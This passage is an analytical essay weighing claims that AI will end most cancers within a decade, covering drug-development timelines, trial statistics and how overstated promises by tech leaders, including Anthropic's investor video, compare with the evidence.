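Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what AI could achieve if all goes well, gives the reasons for expecting such speed. Together with later interviews, it comes down to five premises:

1. AI will soon match the best scientists at everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out.
2. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, so AI could make them at least ten times as often.
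3. Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI can work on many at once.
4. Clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Trials of much better drugs could take about a year.
5. Doctors and patients will use the new treatments, as they generally have with successful drugs.

If all this holds, Amodei expects biology and medicine to make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. That progress would include eliminating most cancers, as McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay. The five to ten years would begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei thought could be as early as 2026. He calls these forecasts guesses and accepts that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

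Even if all five premises hold, 50 years of progress may not be enough. At its recent pace of 1.5% a year, the American cancer death rate would fall by 53% in another 50 years, and by 78% in 100. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which no laboratory discovery can repeat. This extrapolation is crude, because a few great discoveries could do more than decades of average ones. But keeping the promise would require either the 100 years of progress at the top of Amodei's range or more effective advances than medicine has recently made.

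### Quick answers in mathematics, slow ones in medicine

The first premise looks much stronger now than in 2024. AI has since shown that it can do original intellectual work. It has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Mathematics and software, however, give quick, clear feedback. A proof-checking program can confirm in minutes that every step of a proof follows, and a programmer can run new code thousands of times a day. A model can therefore make a huge number of attempts, in training and while working on a problem, and keep the ones that succeed. But a researcher who wants to know whether a drug prevents deaths after bowel cancer surgery may wait five years for one answer, and chance can still distort it. If trials take three years each, and researchers use the results of one to design the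 next, they can finish only three in a decade.

The physician Emilia Javorsky makes the fullest argument of this kind in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She writes that AI excels where the rules are complete or the data plentiful, and that biology offers neither. A game of chess can be played quickly and has a clear result, but the rules of a patient's body are unknown, and doctors may learn only years later whether a treatment worked. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so she has a stake in this debate, as Amodei does through his company.

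Amodei anticipated part of this objection in his essay. He argues that AI will be a "virtual biologist" that runs experiments to get the data it lacks, not just a tool for analysing existing data, as critics imagine. Claude ran Anthropic's protein-design project almost unaided, which gives this some support, but the project tested only binding, which a laboratory can measure within days.

Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly, also doubts that general-purpose language models are the right tool. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that they are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learned from human language. He expects more from many narrow models, each built for one kind of prediction. That distinction matters less now that a language model can operate narrow models, as Claude did. Ricks also says that predicting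 a protein's structure, AI's best-known success in biology, accounts for perhaps one thousandth of the problems in drug discovery, and that objection is harder to answer.

Ricks expects slow progress mainly because data are missing. In an interview summarised in DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026), he estimates that people understand perhaps 10% to 15% of biology. He says they would need to understand more than half before AI could reliably predict how complex living systems behave. Nobody can measure how much of biology remains unknown, so these percentages are impressions. Another critic, Rich Law, estimates that data exist for less than 1% of biology.

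To fill the gaps, Ricks proposes robot laboratories that run experiments day and night, possibly with public funding. Lilly and the chip maker Nvidia plan to spend up to $1 billion over five years on a joint laboratory that will work on biological models and robotics. This is close to what Amodei's virtual biologist would do. Ricks and Amodei disagree less about the method than about how long it will take to fill the gaps.

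### Whether talent is what biology lacks

Amodei gives three reasons to think that talent limits great discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many began as small, poorly funded projects. Many could also have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but nobody turned it into a gene-editing tool for another 25 years. In a later interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, Amodei traces the idea to someone who happened to attend a lecture on bacterial immunity.

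These reasons are suggestive, but each has another explanation. Scientists who make one discovery get more money and better students, which helps them make the next. Histories of small projects that succeeded leave out the thousands that failed. The link between bacterial immunity and gene editing looks obvious only in hindsight. In 1990 it was one of countless possible connections between known facts, and even a very clever reader would have had to test many of them to find the one that worked. AI can propose connections with almost no effort, but researchers still have to test them in experiments.

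The history of the weight-loss drugs that made Lilly rich supports both sides. Ricks tells it in Thompson (2026), *Why AI Is 'Not Particularly Good' at Curing Disease*. Researchers described the effect of gut hormones in the early 1970s, but the natural hormones last only seven or eight minutes in the body. In the late 1980s, a doctor in the Bronx found a longer-lasting version in a lizard, the Gila monster. Lilly and a partner launched a diabetes drug based on it in 2006, and a patient on the cover of Lilly's next annual report mentioned that she was losing weight. No obesity drug of this type became famous until 2021.

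As Amodei argues, a sharper team might have followed up that patient's remark years sooner. But the company did study weight loss at the time, and stopped raising the dose because patients felt too sick. It had to engineer a drug that lasted a week, then test how well people tolerated it. AI might well have designed the longer-lasting drug faster, but researchers would still have had to give it to patients to find out how it made them feel.

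Javorsky argues that medicine already has more brilliant scientists than it can use. By some estimates, the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, but Javorsky says this barely changed cancer mortality or the number of new drugs. Her father died of oesophageal cancer, for which five-year survival has risen from about 20% to 21.9% in 14 years.

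That is a terrible record for one disease, but the general claim is too strong. The American cancer death rate has fallen by a third since 1991, partly because of better treatment. The doubling of "knowledge" probably reflects growth in publications more than growth in understanding. Still, a literature too large for people to read is a good reason to want AI. Javorsky argues more convincingly that poor data, regulation, and incentives that reward the wrong projects hold back good ideas.

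Suppose Amodei is right that major discoveries drive half of progress and that AI makes them ten times as often. The gain then depends on how these discoveries combine with the other half of progress. If the two halves add up, the total rate rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5, or 5.5 times the old one, and a decade brings 55 years of progress. If each major discovery needs an equal amount of slow, ordinary work before it helps anyone, the time per advance falls only to 0.5 + 0.05, or 0.55 of the old time, and a decade brings about 18 years of progress. Amodei assumes something close to the first case, writing that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries, but drug development looks more like the second.

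### Better tests or more candidates

Drug companies have already tried scaling up their research, with poor results. Scannell and Bosley (2016) point out in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year through the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. But the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

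Scannell and Bosley explain this with a model in which every candidate drug has two scores. One, Y, is its result in laboratory tests. The other, R, is how well it would do in people. A company doesn't know R until the trials are over, so it takes forward the candidates whose laboratory score reaches some threshold y. A candidate succeeds if its score in people reaches a second threshold, r. The share of chosen candidates that succeed is:

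share that succeed = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

This is the positive predictive value again, applied to drugs instead of patients. Testing more candidates lets the company raise y and take only the best. But the benefit depends on the correlation between the two scores, which Scannell and Bosley call predictive validity. If the correlation is 1, the laboratory ranks drugs by how well they work in patients, but if it is 0, the top scorer among a million candidates is no better than one picked at random.

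In a made-up example of the model, both scores follow a bell curve, one candidate in 100 would work in people, and the company takes forward the candidate with the best laboratory score.

| Candidates tested | Correlation with results in people | Chance that the best one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 27% |
| 1 million | 0.4 | 34% |
| 10 million | 0.4 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 44% |

A slightly better test helps more here than testing 100 times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley find that, over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 outweighs a tenfold increase in the number tested, although most researchers would hardly notice a difference of 0.1. Adding more mediocre tests does not make up for the lack of a good one. In one of their examples, finding each good drug takes 14 candidates using one test with a correlation of 0.9, 33 using two tests at 0.7,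 and 70 using three at 0.6.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that costs have risen because research has shifted toward diseases that lack good models. When an animal or cell model predicts human results well, companies use it to find effective drugs, and the disease then needs less research. This hypothesis is hard to check, because nobody can measure how well a model predicts human results until many drugs have gone through trials. Encouragingly for cancer, drug approvals began to rise around 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better models for rare diseases and for cancers with clear genetic causes.

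So the benefit of AI depends on which quantity it changes. Software that generates molecules mainly increases the number of candidates. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell warns that an AI trained on data from poor biological models only produces wrong answers faster. Simulated cells that behaved like a patient's tumour would raise the correlation, but current ones often predict no better than simple averages. Amodei does expect AI to create better cell and animal models, so Scannell and Bosley's work doesn't refute his essay, but it identifies these models as the improvement on which the rest of his forecast depends.

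### Ten times faster discovery

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for trials and review. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, discovery takes 0.4 years and the total falls to 8.4. The whole process is then only 1.4 times as fast, and even instant discovery would leave the eight years of trials and review.

Working on many drugs at once, as the third premise proposes, would produce more drugs but wouldn't make any of them arrive sooner. If AI started drug projects at ten times the usual rate from January 2027, with the same chance of success, the first approvals would come in the middle of 2035. By the end of 2036, patients would have the results of projects begun in the first 1.6 years, equal to 16 years of ordinary output. That would be an extraordinary advance, but nearly all of it would arrive in the last year and a half of the decade, too late to have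 much effect on death rates by its end.

Developing ten times as many drugs would also take far more money and patients. Ricks estimates that a new drug costs $3.5 billion to $4 billion, including failures, with more than 60% of that spent in late development. Lilly spent $13.3 billion on research and development in 2025, enough for three or four drugs a year at that price. Trials already take more than a year to enrol patients, and additional trials would compete for the same people. A higher success rate would ease both problems.

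### A target found in 2027

The table below gives a more exact timetable, based on the average stage lengths for cancer drugs from Sertkaya and colleagues. It assumes that researchers identify a promising target in January 2027. The second column assumes the usual pace, and the third assumes that laboratory work is ten times faster. The fourth also assumes that the regulator approves the drug after Phase II, based on a surrogate endpoint.

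| Milestone | Usual pace | Laboratory work ten times faster | Also approved after Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I begins | August 2029 | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| Phase II begins | March 2031 | November 2028 | November 2028 |
| Phase III begins | November 2033 | July 2031 | – |
| Review begins | February 2037 | October 2034 | July 2031 |
| Approval | December 2037 | August 2035 | May 2032 |

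Three months from target to first patient is barely realistic, because the company must first make the drug to medical standards and test its safety in animals. Allowing a year instead moves the date in the last column to early 2033. That is a reasonable estimate of the earliest likely approval for a drug that passes every stage, though about 19 in 20 cancer drugs that enter trials fail to do so.

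Exceptional drugs have reached approval faster. Doctors gave imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, to the first patients in June 1998, and the FDA approved it in May 2001. It turned a deadly leukaemia into one that most patients live with for many years. At that pace, a target found in January 2027 could lead to an approved drug by the end of 2030. But researchers had known for more than a decade which faulty protein drives this leukaemia, and nearly every patient has it, whereas most cancers vary more from patient to patient.

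Faster approval can also mean knowing less about how well a drug works. Sotorasib, the first approved drug against the cancer protein KRAS, was approved in 2021 because it shrank lung tumours, less than three years after the first patient received it. In the later Phase III trial, it delayed the cancer's progression by about a month compared with chemotherapy but did not help patients live longer.

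### Why much better drugs need smaller trials

The fourth premise is Amodei's answer to these timetables. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the subject in February 2026, Amodei suggested that trials would become much faster as AI designs better drugs: "let's say, they will take one year". Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and shipping refrigerated vials take as long for a very effective drug as for a useless one.

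The distinction is useful, but Teslo draws it too sharply, because part of a trial's length does depend on how good the drug is. A trial that measures survival has to wait until enough patients have died for the difference between the groups to stand out from chance. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of deaths (or relapses, if the trial counts those):

events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

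HR is the hazard ratio, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. A trial needs about 247 events for a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.7, which is respectable for a cancer drug, and about 37 for one with a hazard ratio of 0.4.

Suppose an advanced cancer kills half of patients within a year on the existing treatment. A new drug with a hazard ratio of 0.7 would raise median survival from 12 months to 17, and a trial of 400 patients would have to follow them for about 20 months to record the 247 deaths it needs. A drug with a ratio of 0.4 would raise median survival to 30 months. After a year, a trial of only 100 patients would record about 25 deaths on the existing treatment and 12 on the new drug, which is enough to show the benefit. Amodei's one-year trial is therefore possible for a very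 good drug against a very deadly cancer, if doctors can enrol the patients quickly.

It is much less plausible for earlier cancers, where a cure is most likely. If only 5% of patients relapse or die each year on existing treatment, a trial of 400 patients would need almost three years to produce 37 relapses or deaths, even with a hazard ratio of 0.4. Small trials also miss rare harms. If none of 50 patients dies from a drug's side effects, the true risk could still be as high as 6%.

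The melanoma vaccine's hazard ratio of 0.58 in Phase III implies that about 106 relapses or deaths would have been enough to detect its effect. The vaccine still took nine years to get from its first trial to the Phase III result, because the companies also had to learn how to make it, find a dose and run a smaller trial first. Drugs with a hazard ratio near 0.4 for death are also rare, and Amodei likewise says that the average cancer drug adds only a few months of life.

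The essay's example of a fast success is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared after about nine months. Those trials enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers during a pandemic, so many infections occurred within weeks, and governments paid for factories before the results were known. Cancers, however, return over years, and more funding would not make them return sooner.

### Trial reform, surrogates and old drugs

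Optimists can reply that the rules for trials can be changed. Teslo, who is hopeful about AI despite her criticism, wants the United States to copy Australia for most early trials. There, an ethics committee reviews the study and the researchers only notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop it. American researchers need an ethics review and must also apply to the FDA before they begin. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start treating patients about twice as fast.

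The gain would be larger than the months saved on each drug. Teslo divides trials into those that mainly confirm that a drug works and those from which researchers mainly learn how it behaves in the body. Small, early trials are the second kind, and AI needs their results because data from mice and cultured cells predict human responses poorly. More early trials could improve the correlation that matters so much in Scannell and Bosley's model. If wider reforms also halved the time for every trial phase and the review, a target found in January 2027 could lead to a fully tested drug by about March 2032, allowing a year for laboratory work.

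Better surrogate endpoints would save even more time. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found the FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. Shorter trials leave a company more years of patent protection, and the study estimated that each year saved raises investment by 7% to 23%. AI could help find new surrogates by searching records of old trials. But researchers needed 12 years to get bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis, largely because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for the work.

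Osteoporosis also shows why better predictions alone may not bring many new drugs. Tests in rats predict the effect of bone drugs so well that 84% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late development. Teslo blames the cost of trials, which need 10,000 to 16,000 people followed for three to five years. Scannell and Bosley's theory suggests a second reason, that the good rat model has already produced effective drugs and left less room for improvement. Trial cost is less of an obstacle for cancer, since tumours grow or shrink within months.

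Finding new uses for old drugs is another shortcut. A drug already on the market has passed its safety tests, so a new use found in January 2027 could go straight to Phase II and have results by September 2029. Scannell and Bosley note that practising doctors have discovered many new uses by observation, with only about 1,000 approved drugs available. AI could search the same drugs far more systematically. Some of them probably are useful cancer treatments, though it would be surprising if drugs designed for other purposes could end most cancers.

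The last reply is that experts keep underestimating AI. Amodei points to AlphaFold, which outdid decades of physics modelling, and the recent results in mathematics are stronger evidence. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who says software will never discover something, but a weaker reason to doubt oncologists about how long trials take, because their estimate is based on how fast tumours return and how fast hospitals enrol patients. People have also overestimated AI, as the buyers of Watson for Oncology found.

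### What each side needs to be true

On the timelines above, a drug that goes through all three phases at the usual pace must reach its first patient by about July 2028 to meet Amodei's deadline of late 2036. One that wins approval after Phase II has until about October 2031, and one as fast as imatinib has until the end of 2033. For the optimists to be right, AI must therefore find, within roughly two to seven years, enough such drugs for most of the hundred or more types of cancer. The drugs must have effects that few cancer drugs have ever had, and keep working as tumours evolve. Regulators must also accept early evidence, and that evidence must turn out to be right.

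The fifth premise must hold too. The low uptake of lung cancer screening shows that a proven method can miss most of the people it could help, although new drugs spread faster than most medical advice. On the website AI vs Cancer, Javorsky proposes, among other things, making better use of existing treatments and closing gaps in access to them. This would prevent deaths without any new discovery, and would still be necessary after one.

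The sceptics have much less to prove, because a drug must pass each step in turn and one slow step is enough to miss the deadline. Ricks named two slow steps in a post that Marcus (2026) quotes in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. He wrote that the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and that proof from randomised trials in people is "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is very optimistic about AI in health, and Karl Lauterbach, a physician and Germany's former health minister, both call the goal impossible. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, considers it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as they do with HIV.

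The sceptics are very probably right that AI won't end most cancers within ten years, but nobody knows enough about drugs that haven't been designed yet to call it impossible. Ricks's forecast that progress will be "steady and incremental" is less certain. If AI learned to choose targets well enough that Phase II trials of cancer drugs succeeded half the time instead of about a quarter, the same number of trials would bring roughly twice as many drugs to patients. The cancer death rate might then fall by 3% a year or more in the late 2030s. The first good evidence of whether this is happening should come from around 2030 onwards, in Phase II results for drugs whose targets AI chooses in the next couple of years.

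## When a hopeful forecast becomes an overstated promise

A promise is overstated when its claim is stronger or its timeline shorter than the evidence given for it supports. People can often judge this when they hear the promise, without waiting ten years for the outcome. A forecast can fail without having been overstated. For example, a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has made no mistake if it then rains.

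### Forecasts, hopes, sales claims and deception

A forecast is easiest to judge when it states a probability, such as "a 20% chance that the American cancer death rate will halve by 2036". Anyone can score it afterwards with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If the death rate doesn't halve, a person who said 20% scores 0.04 and a person who said 90% scores 0.81. It takes dozens of such scores to show whose confidence deserves attention.

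Some hopeful forecasts are conditional, such as "if AI becomes as capable as the best biologists, it could end most cancers". A forecast like this is wrong only if the condition is met and the cures still don't arrive, so if the condition is vague, the speaker can always say it hasn't been met yet. Amodei's 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, did define its condition, "powerful AI", as a system that is, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

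A sales claim is meant to get someone to buy a product or shares in a company. It may be accurate, and it can be a forecast or a hope.

A false claim is deceptive only if the speaker disbelieves it or hides facts that undermine it. In 2022, a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding investors. She had told them that her company, Theranos, had a machine that could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, while the company was running most of its tests on other firms' equipment. Her claims were about what the machine could already do, so prosecutors could compare them with the laboratory's records. Nobody can check a claim about 2036 that way, so showing that it is deceptive usually takes evidence of what the speaker privately believed.

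### Five tests for a promise

To judge whether a promise is overstated, readers can check whether it has a date and names a measurable outcome, and whether the speaker states the conditions and offers evidence. They can also check whether the speaker stands to gain if people believe it.

A promise needs a date and a measurable outcome, or no one can show that it failed. If the outcome is vague, people can disagree about whether the promise was kept. For example, if the cancer death rate halved by 2036, AI companies could say that they had nearly solved cancer, while oncologists could point to the millions still dying of it. Any conditions should appear next to the promise, because few people who see a clip will look up the essay it came from.

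Evidence for a promise has to be about the outcome promised. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cites AlphaFold's predicted protein structures as an example of AI's scientific potential. These are excellent evidence that AI can predict structures, but weak evidence that it can cure a disease. Hassabis says that structure prediction is only one part of making a medicine.

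A speaker's financial interest is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it does not make a claim false. Drug companies that doubt the AI companies' promises have interests too, since they do not want investors to expect software firms to replace them.

A forecast by Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, does fairly well on these tests. He says that new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could double the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Both outcomes are measurable, and he gives a mechanism for the second. But the forecast includes neither a date nor a probability.

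### Promises that have fallen due

People were setting deadlines for cancer long before today's AI. The table lists four that have passed or nearly passed.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the US National Cancer Institute, 2003 | An end to suffering and death from cancer | 2015 | Almost 600,000 Americans died of cancer that year |
| Jasmin Fisher, Microsoft, 2015 | Cancer "a solved problem" | 2025 | Not met |
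| Andrew Phillips, Microsoft, 2016 | A molecular system that detects disease inside the body becomes "technically possible" | 2021 to 2026 | Arguably met in animals |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto and Google, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Met at most for some narrow tasks |

Microsoft's promise is the best known, though the company never quite made it in the form that people remember. In September 2016, TimesLIVE (2016) reported that Microsoft had "vowed" to solve the problem of cancer within a decade, and The Independent ran the headline *Microsoft will ‘solve’ cancer within the next 10 years*. The title of Microsoft's own announcement included the word "solve", in quotation marks, but the text described "moonshot efforts that could one day" let scientists program cells to fight diseases.

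The ten-year figure in the news reports seems to come from Phillips, who led the company's biological computation group. ICT Health's *Microsoft vows to 'solve' cancer within 10 years* quotes him as saying "It's long term" and adding that a system able to detect disease would be technically possible in five to ten years. Reporters attached his date for detecting disease to the company's much larger goal of "solving" cancer. Phillips's forecast has held up rather well. In 2023 researchers reported in Science that they had engineered bacteria to detect DNA from bowel tumours in mice.

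Journalists had some basis for the larger promise, however. In December 2015 Microsoft had published its researchers' predictions for the coming decade, including Fisher's that "ten years from now, cancer will be a solved problem" (Fortune, 2015). She credited cloud computing, among other things. She gave a date but no measurable outcome, and faster computing was no evidence that doctors would be able to cure more patients. The problem was recognizable without hindsight, since the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2016) mocked the newspaper version as hubris when it appeared.

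Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. People who quote him often leave out the ten-year estimate, which makes the forecast look worse than it was.

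Hinton's claim about the software's ability was partly right. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, software alone found nearly as many breast cancers as two radiologists. But radiologists also interpret many other kinds of scan, perform procedures and advise other doctors, and the number of scans has kept growing. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, The New York Times reported. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

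His advice would have done more harm than his forecast. An American doctor needs about five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist. Hospitals that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have begun to run short in the early 2020s, when the software could not replace them.

### What Ellison, Altman and Hassabis said

Larry Ellison, the chairman of the software company Oracle, spoke at the White House launch of Stargate, a data-centre project, on 21 January 2025. He described a future in which a blood test finds a cancer early, AI designs a vaccine for that person's tumour, and robots make it in about 48 hours. The 48 hours referred to making the vaccine, and Ellison gave no year for when this would be possible, but some listeners took his remarks as a promise of a cancer cure in two days.

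The two-day target for making a vaccine is at least measurable. Moderna has needed roughly six to eight weeks to make each patient's melanoma vaccine, so two days would be a large improvement and might matter for a fast-growing tumour. Meeting the target would not show that the vaccine works. In the Phase III trial of Moderna's vaccine, the benefit appeared only after six months, and faster manufacturing would not have brought the result forward by much. Oracle was one of Stargate's partners and stood to profit from the data centres.

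Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the same event that people would be amazed at how quickly AI would cure one cancer after another. That September, he wrote in a blog post that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, "maybe" AI could work out how to cure cancer. He didn't explain why 10 gigawatts would be enough, or why a shortage of computing power is the obstacle. Because he wrote "maybe", no result could prove him wrong. OpenAI was then seeking money to build data centres on about that scale.

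In his best-known statement, on the American television programme 60 Minutes in April 2025, Hassabis said that AI might one day help to cure all disease. The interviewer asked whether he meant the end of disease, and Hassabis answered that it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, credits Hassabis with the phrase "end of disease", but it was the interviewer's. Hassabis accepted the phrase and added the timescale himself. His hope was hedged, but ending disease is such an extreme outcome that even a hedged forecast of it needs strong evidence.

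Hassabis also says that AI could cut the time it takes to develop a drug from ten years to months or even weeks. Ramesh reports a version of this claim from a talk at the Indian Institute of Science. But the ten years include human trials, and weeks could at best be enough to design the molecule.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted in November 2026 that AI would make significant strides in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). His date is unusually early, but almost anything could count as a significant stride.

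### Anthropic's investor video

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. In a letter to investors, its seven founders wrote that AI would greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". They named cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives no deadline. The founders also wrote in the letter that Anthropic's work can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes", a much smaller claim that customers can check.

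The next day the company announced partnerships with six drug developers, as well as drug programmes of its own. Ramesh reports that it acknowledged most of this work was preclinical, meaning the treatments had not been tested in people.

In a video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He added that "if we do this right", AI could create "an age of miracles". He also argued that the company that handles the risks well will be the one society trusts to deliver the benefits.

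The claim was stronger than the one in Amodei's 2024 essay. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compares the two. In the essay, the timeline began only once powerful AI existed, and Amodei accepted that some rare or difficult cancers might persist. For Alzheimer's disease he emphasised prevention, because existing damage might be hard to undo, and for heart disease he wrote of better treatments. In the video, he said all four diseases would become relics, on a timeline that had already begun.

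Amodei also wrote in the essay that reductions of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases seemed possible. Achieving that for deaths in ten years would take a fall of about 26% a year (0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05), compared with the recent 1.5%. This forecast is extremely ambitious, but readers could later check it against the death rate, which they couldn't do with "relics of the past."

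Amodei had been more careful on other occasions. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that the technology itself was more predictable, but that it was "harder to say" when it would drive medical cures. In August 2026, he wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026). *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. A month later, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

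Doctors and drug makers responded to the video within a day. Karl Lauterbach called the goal impossible for Alzheimer's disease and mental illness as well as cancer. Many of the critics were not hostile to AI. Rod Wong, a physician who described himself as an "AI bull", expected much shorter timelines but pointed to required steps such as animal experiments and manufacturing. Rich Law expected AI to deliver a few better drugs, slightly faster. Marcus, who collected these replies, is a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims and had just told readers that he would not buy Anthropic's shares, so his selection is not a representative sample of doctors' opinions. But it includes Dave Ricks and Eric Topol, neither of whom opposes AI in general.

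News reports also quoted Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, as saying "complete BS". Ramesh makes clear that Leiden was referring to a different claim, that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. Leiden said that Vertex had assessed about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug by itself. This is useful evidence about what present tools can do alone, but weaker evidence about what chemists can do with them or what the tools of 2036 will be able to do.

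Several people compared Amodei to Holmes. The journalist Charlotte Alter asked what the meaningful difference was if both used "can" to mean that something might one day be possible. Holmes misdescribed a machine that investors believed already existed, whereas Anthropic had told the public two weeks earlier that most of its drug work had not reached patients.

Amodei also seems to believe what he said. He had published the argument two years before the share sale, and he has a personal reason to care about the speed of medicine. His father died of a disease whose cure rate rose to about 95% within three or four years of his death (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*). None of this is evidence that cancer will be gone by 2036. On the five tests, his statement gave a date but no measurable outcome, and it left out the condition on which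 the essay's timetable depended. The evidence from Anthropic's own programmes was mostly from before human trials, and the company was about to raise money. The promise was overstated, but nothing published so far shows that it was deceptive.

TechSpot reports that the biotech executive Rami Elghandour said using such a claim to sell shares reeked "of desperation". Desperation seems unlikely, given the strong demand for the shares. Anthropic sold them at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and the offering totaled $81.3 billion. Nobody can say how much of that total, if any, was due to one sentence about disease.

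A company representative told Business Insider that Anthropic had opened a laboratory in San Francisco to explore how AI can support basic research in biology, according to 박 (2026), in *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*. The reported reply did not defend the deadline. Amodei was more careful once the shares were trading. In remarks quoted in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he still thought that AI, working with people, could compress a century of medical progress into a decade, but he added that "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time. Investors would have had a fairer picture if he had said that in the video.

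### How exaggeration gets into health news

Researchers have studied exaggeration mainly in news about finished studies, where they can compare each claim with the original paper. In the best-known analysis, published in The BMJ in 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. They looked for advice that went beyond the paper's, claims of cause and effect based only on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from studies of animals or cells.

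| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the press release did | News stories containing it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

One study found that much of the exaggeration people usually blame on journalists was already in the universities' press releases, which researchers normally approve. The study could not prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated stories, because a press officer and a reporter might independently exaggerate the same exciting finding.

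Rachel Adams and colleagues, including Sumner, tested this in a randomised trial published in BMC Medicine in 2019. Nine press offices at journals, universities and funders supplied 312 press releases. The researchers randomly assigned some to have their headline and main claim edited to match the strength of the evidence, and some to have a statement added about whether the study could show cause and effect. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the press release had been assigned the headline and claim edits, and 52% when it had not.

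That difference is small, partly because press officers did not always keep the edits, and some of the unedited press releases were careful anyway. When the researchers compared press releases by their actual content, the figures were 60% and 32%. This second comparison was not randomized, so the true effect probably lies somewhere between the two results. More practically for press offices, caution did not reduce news coverage, as journalists covered 55% of the press releases in both groups.

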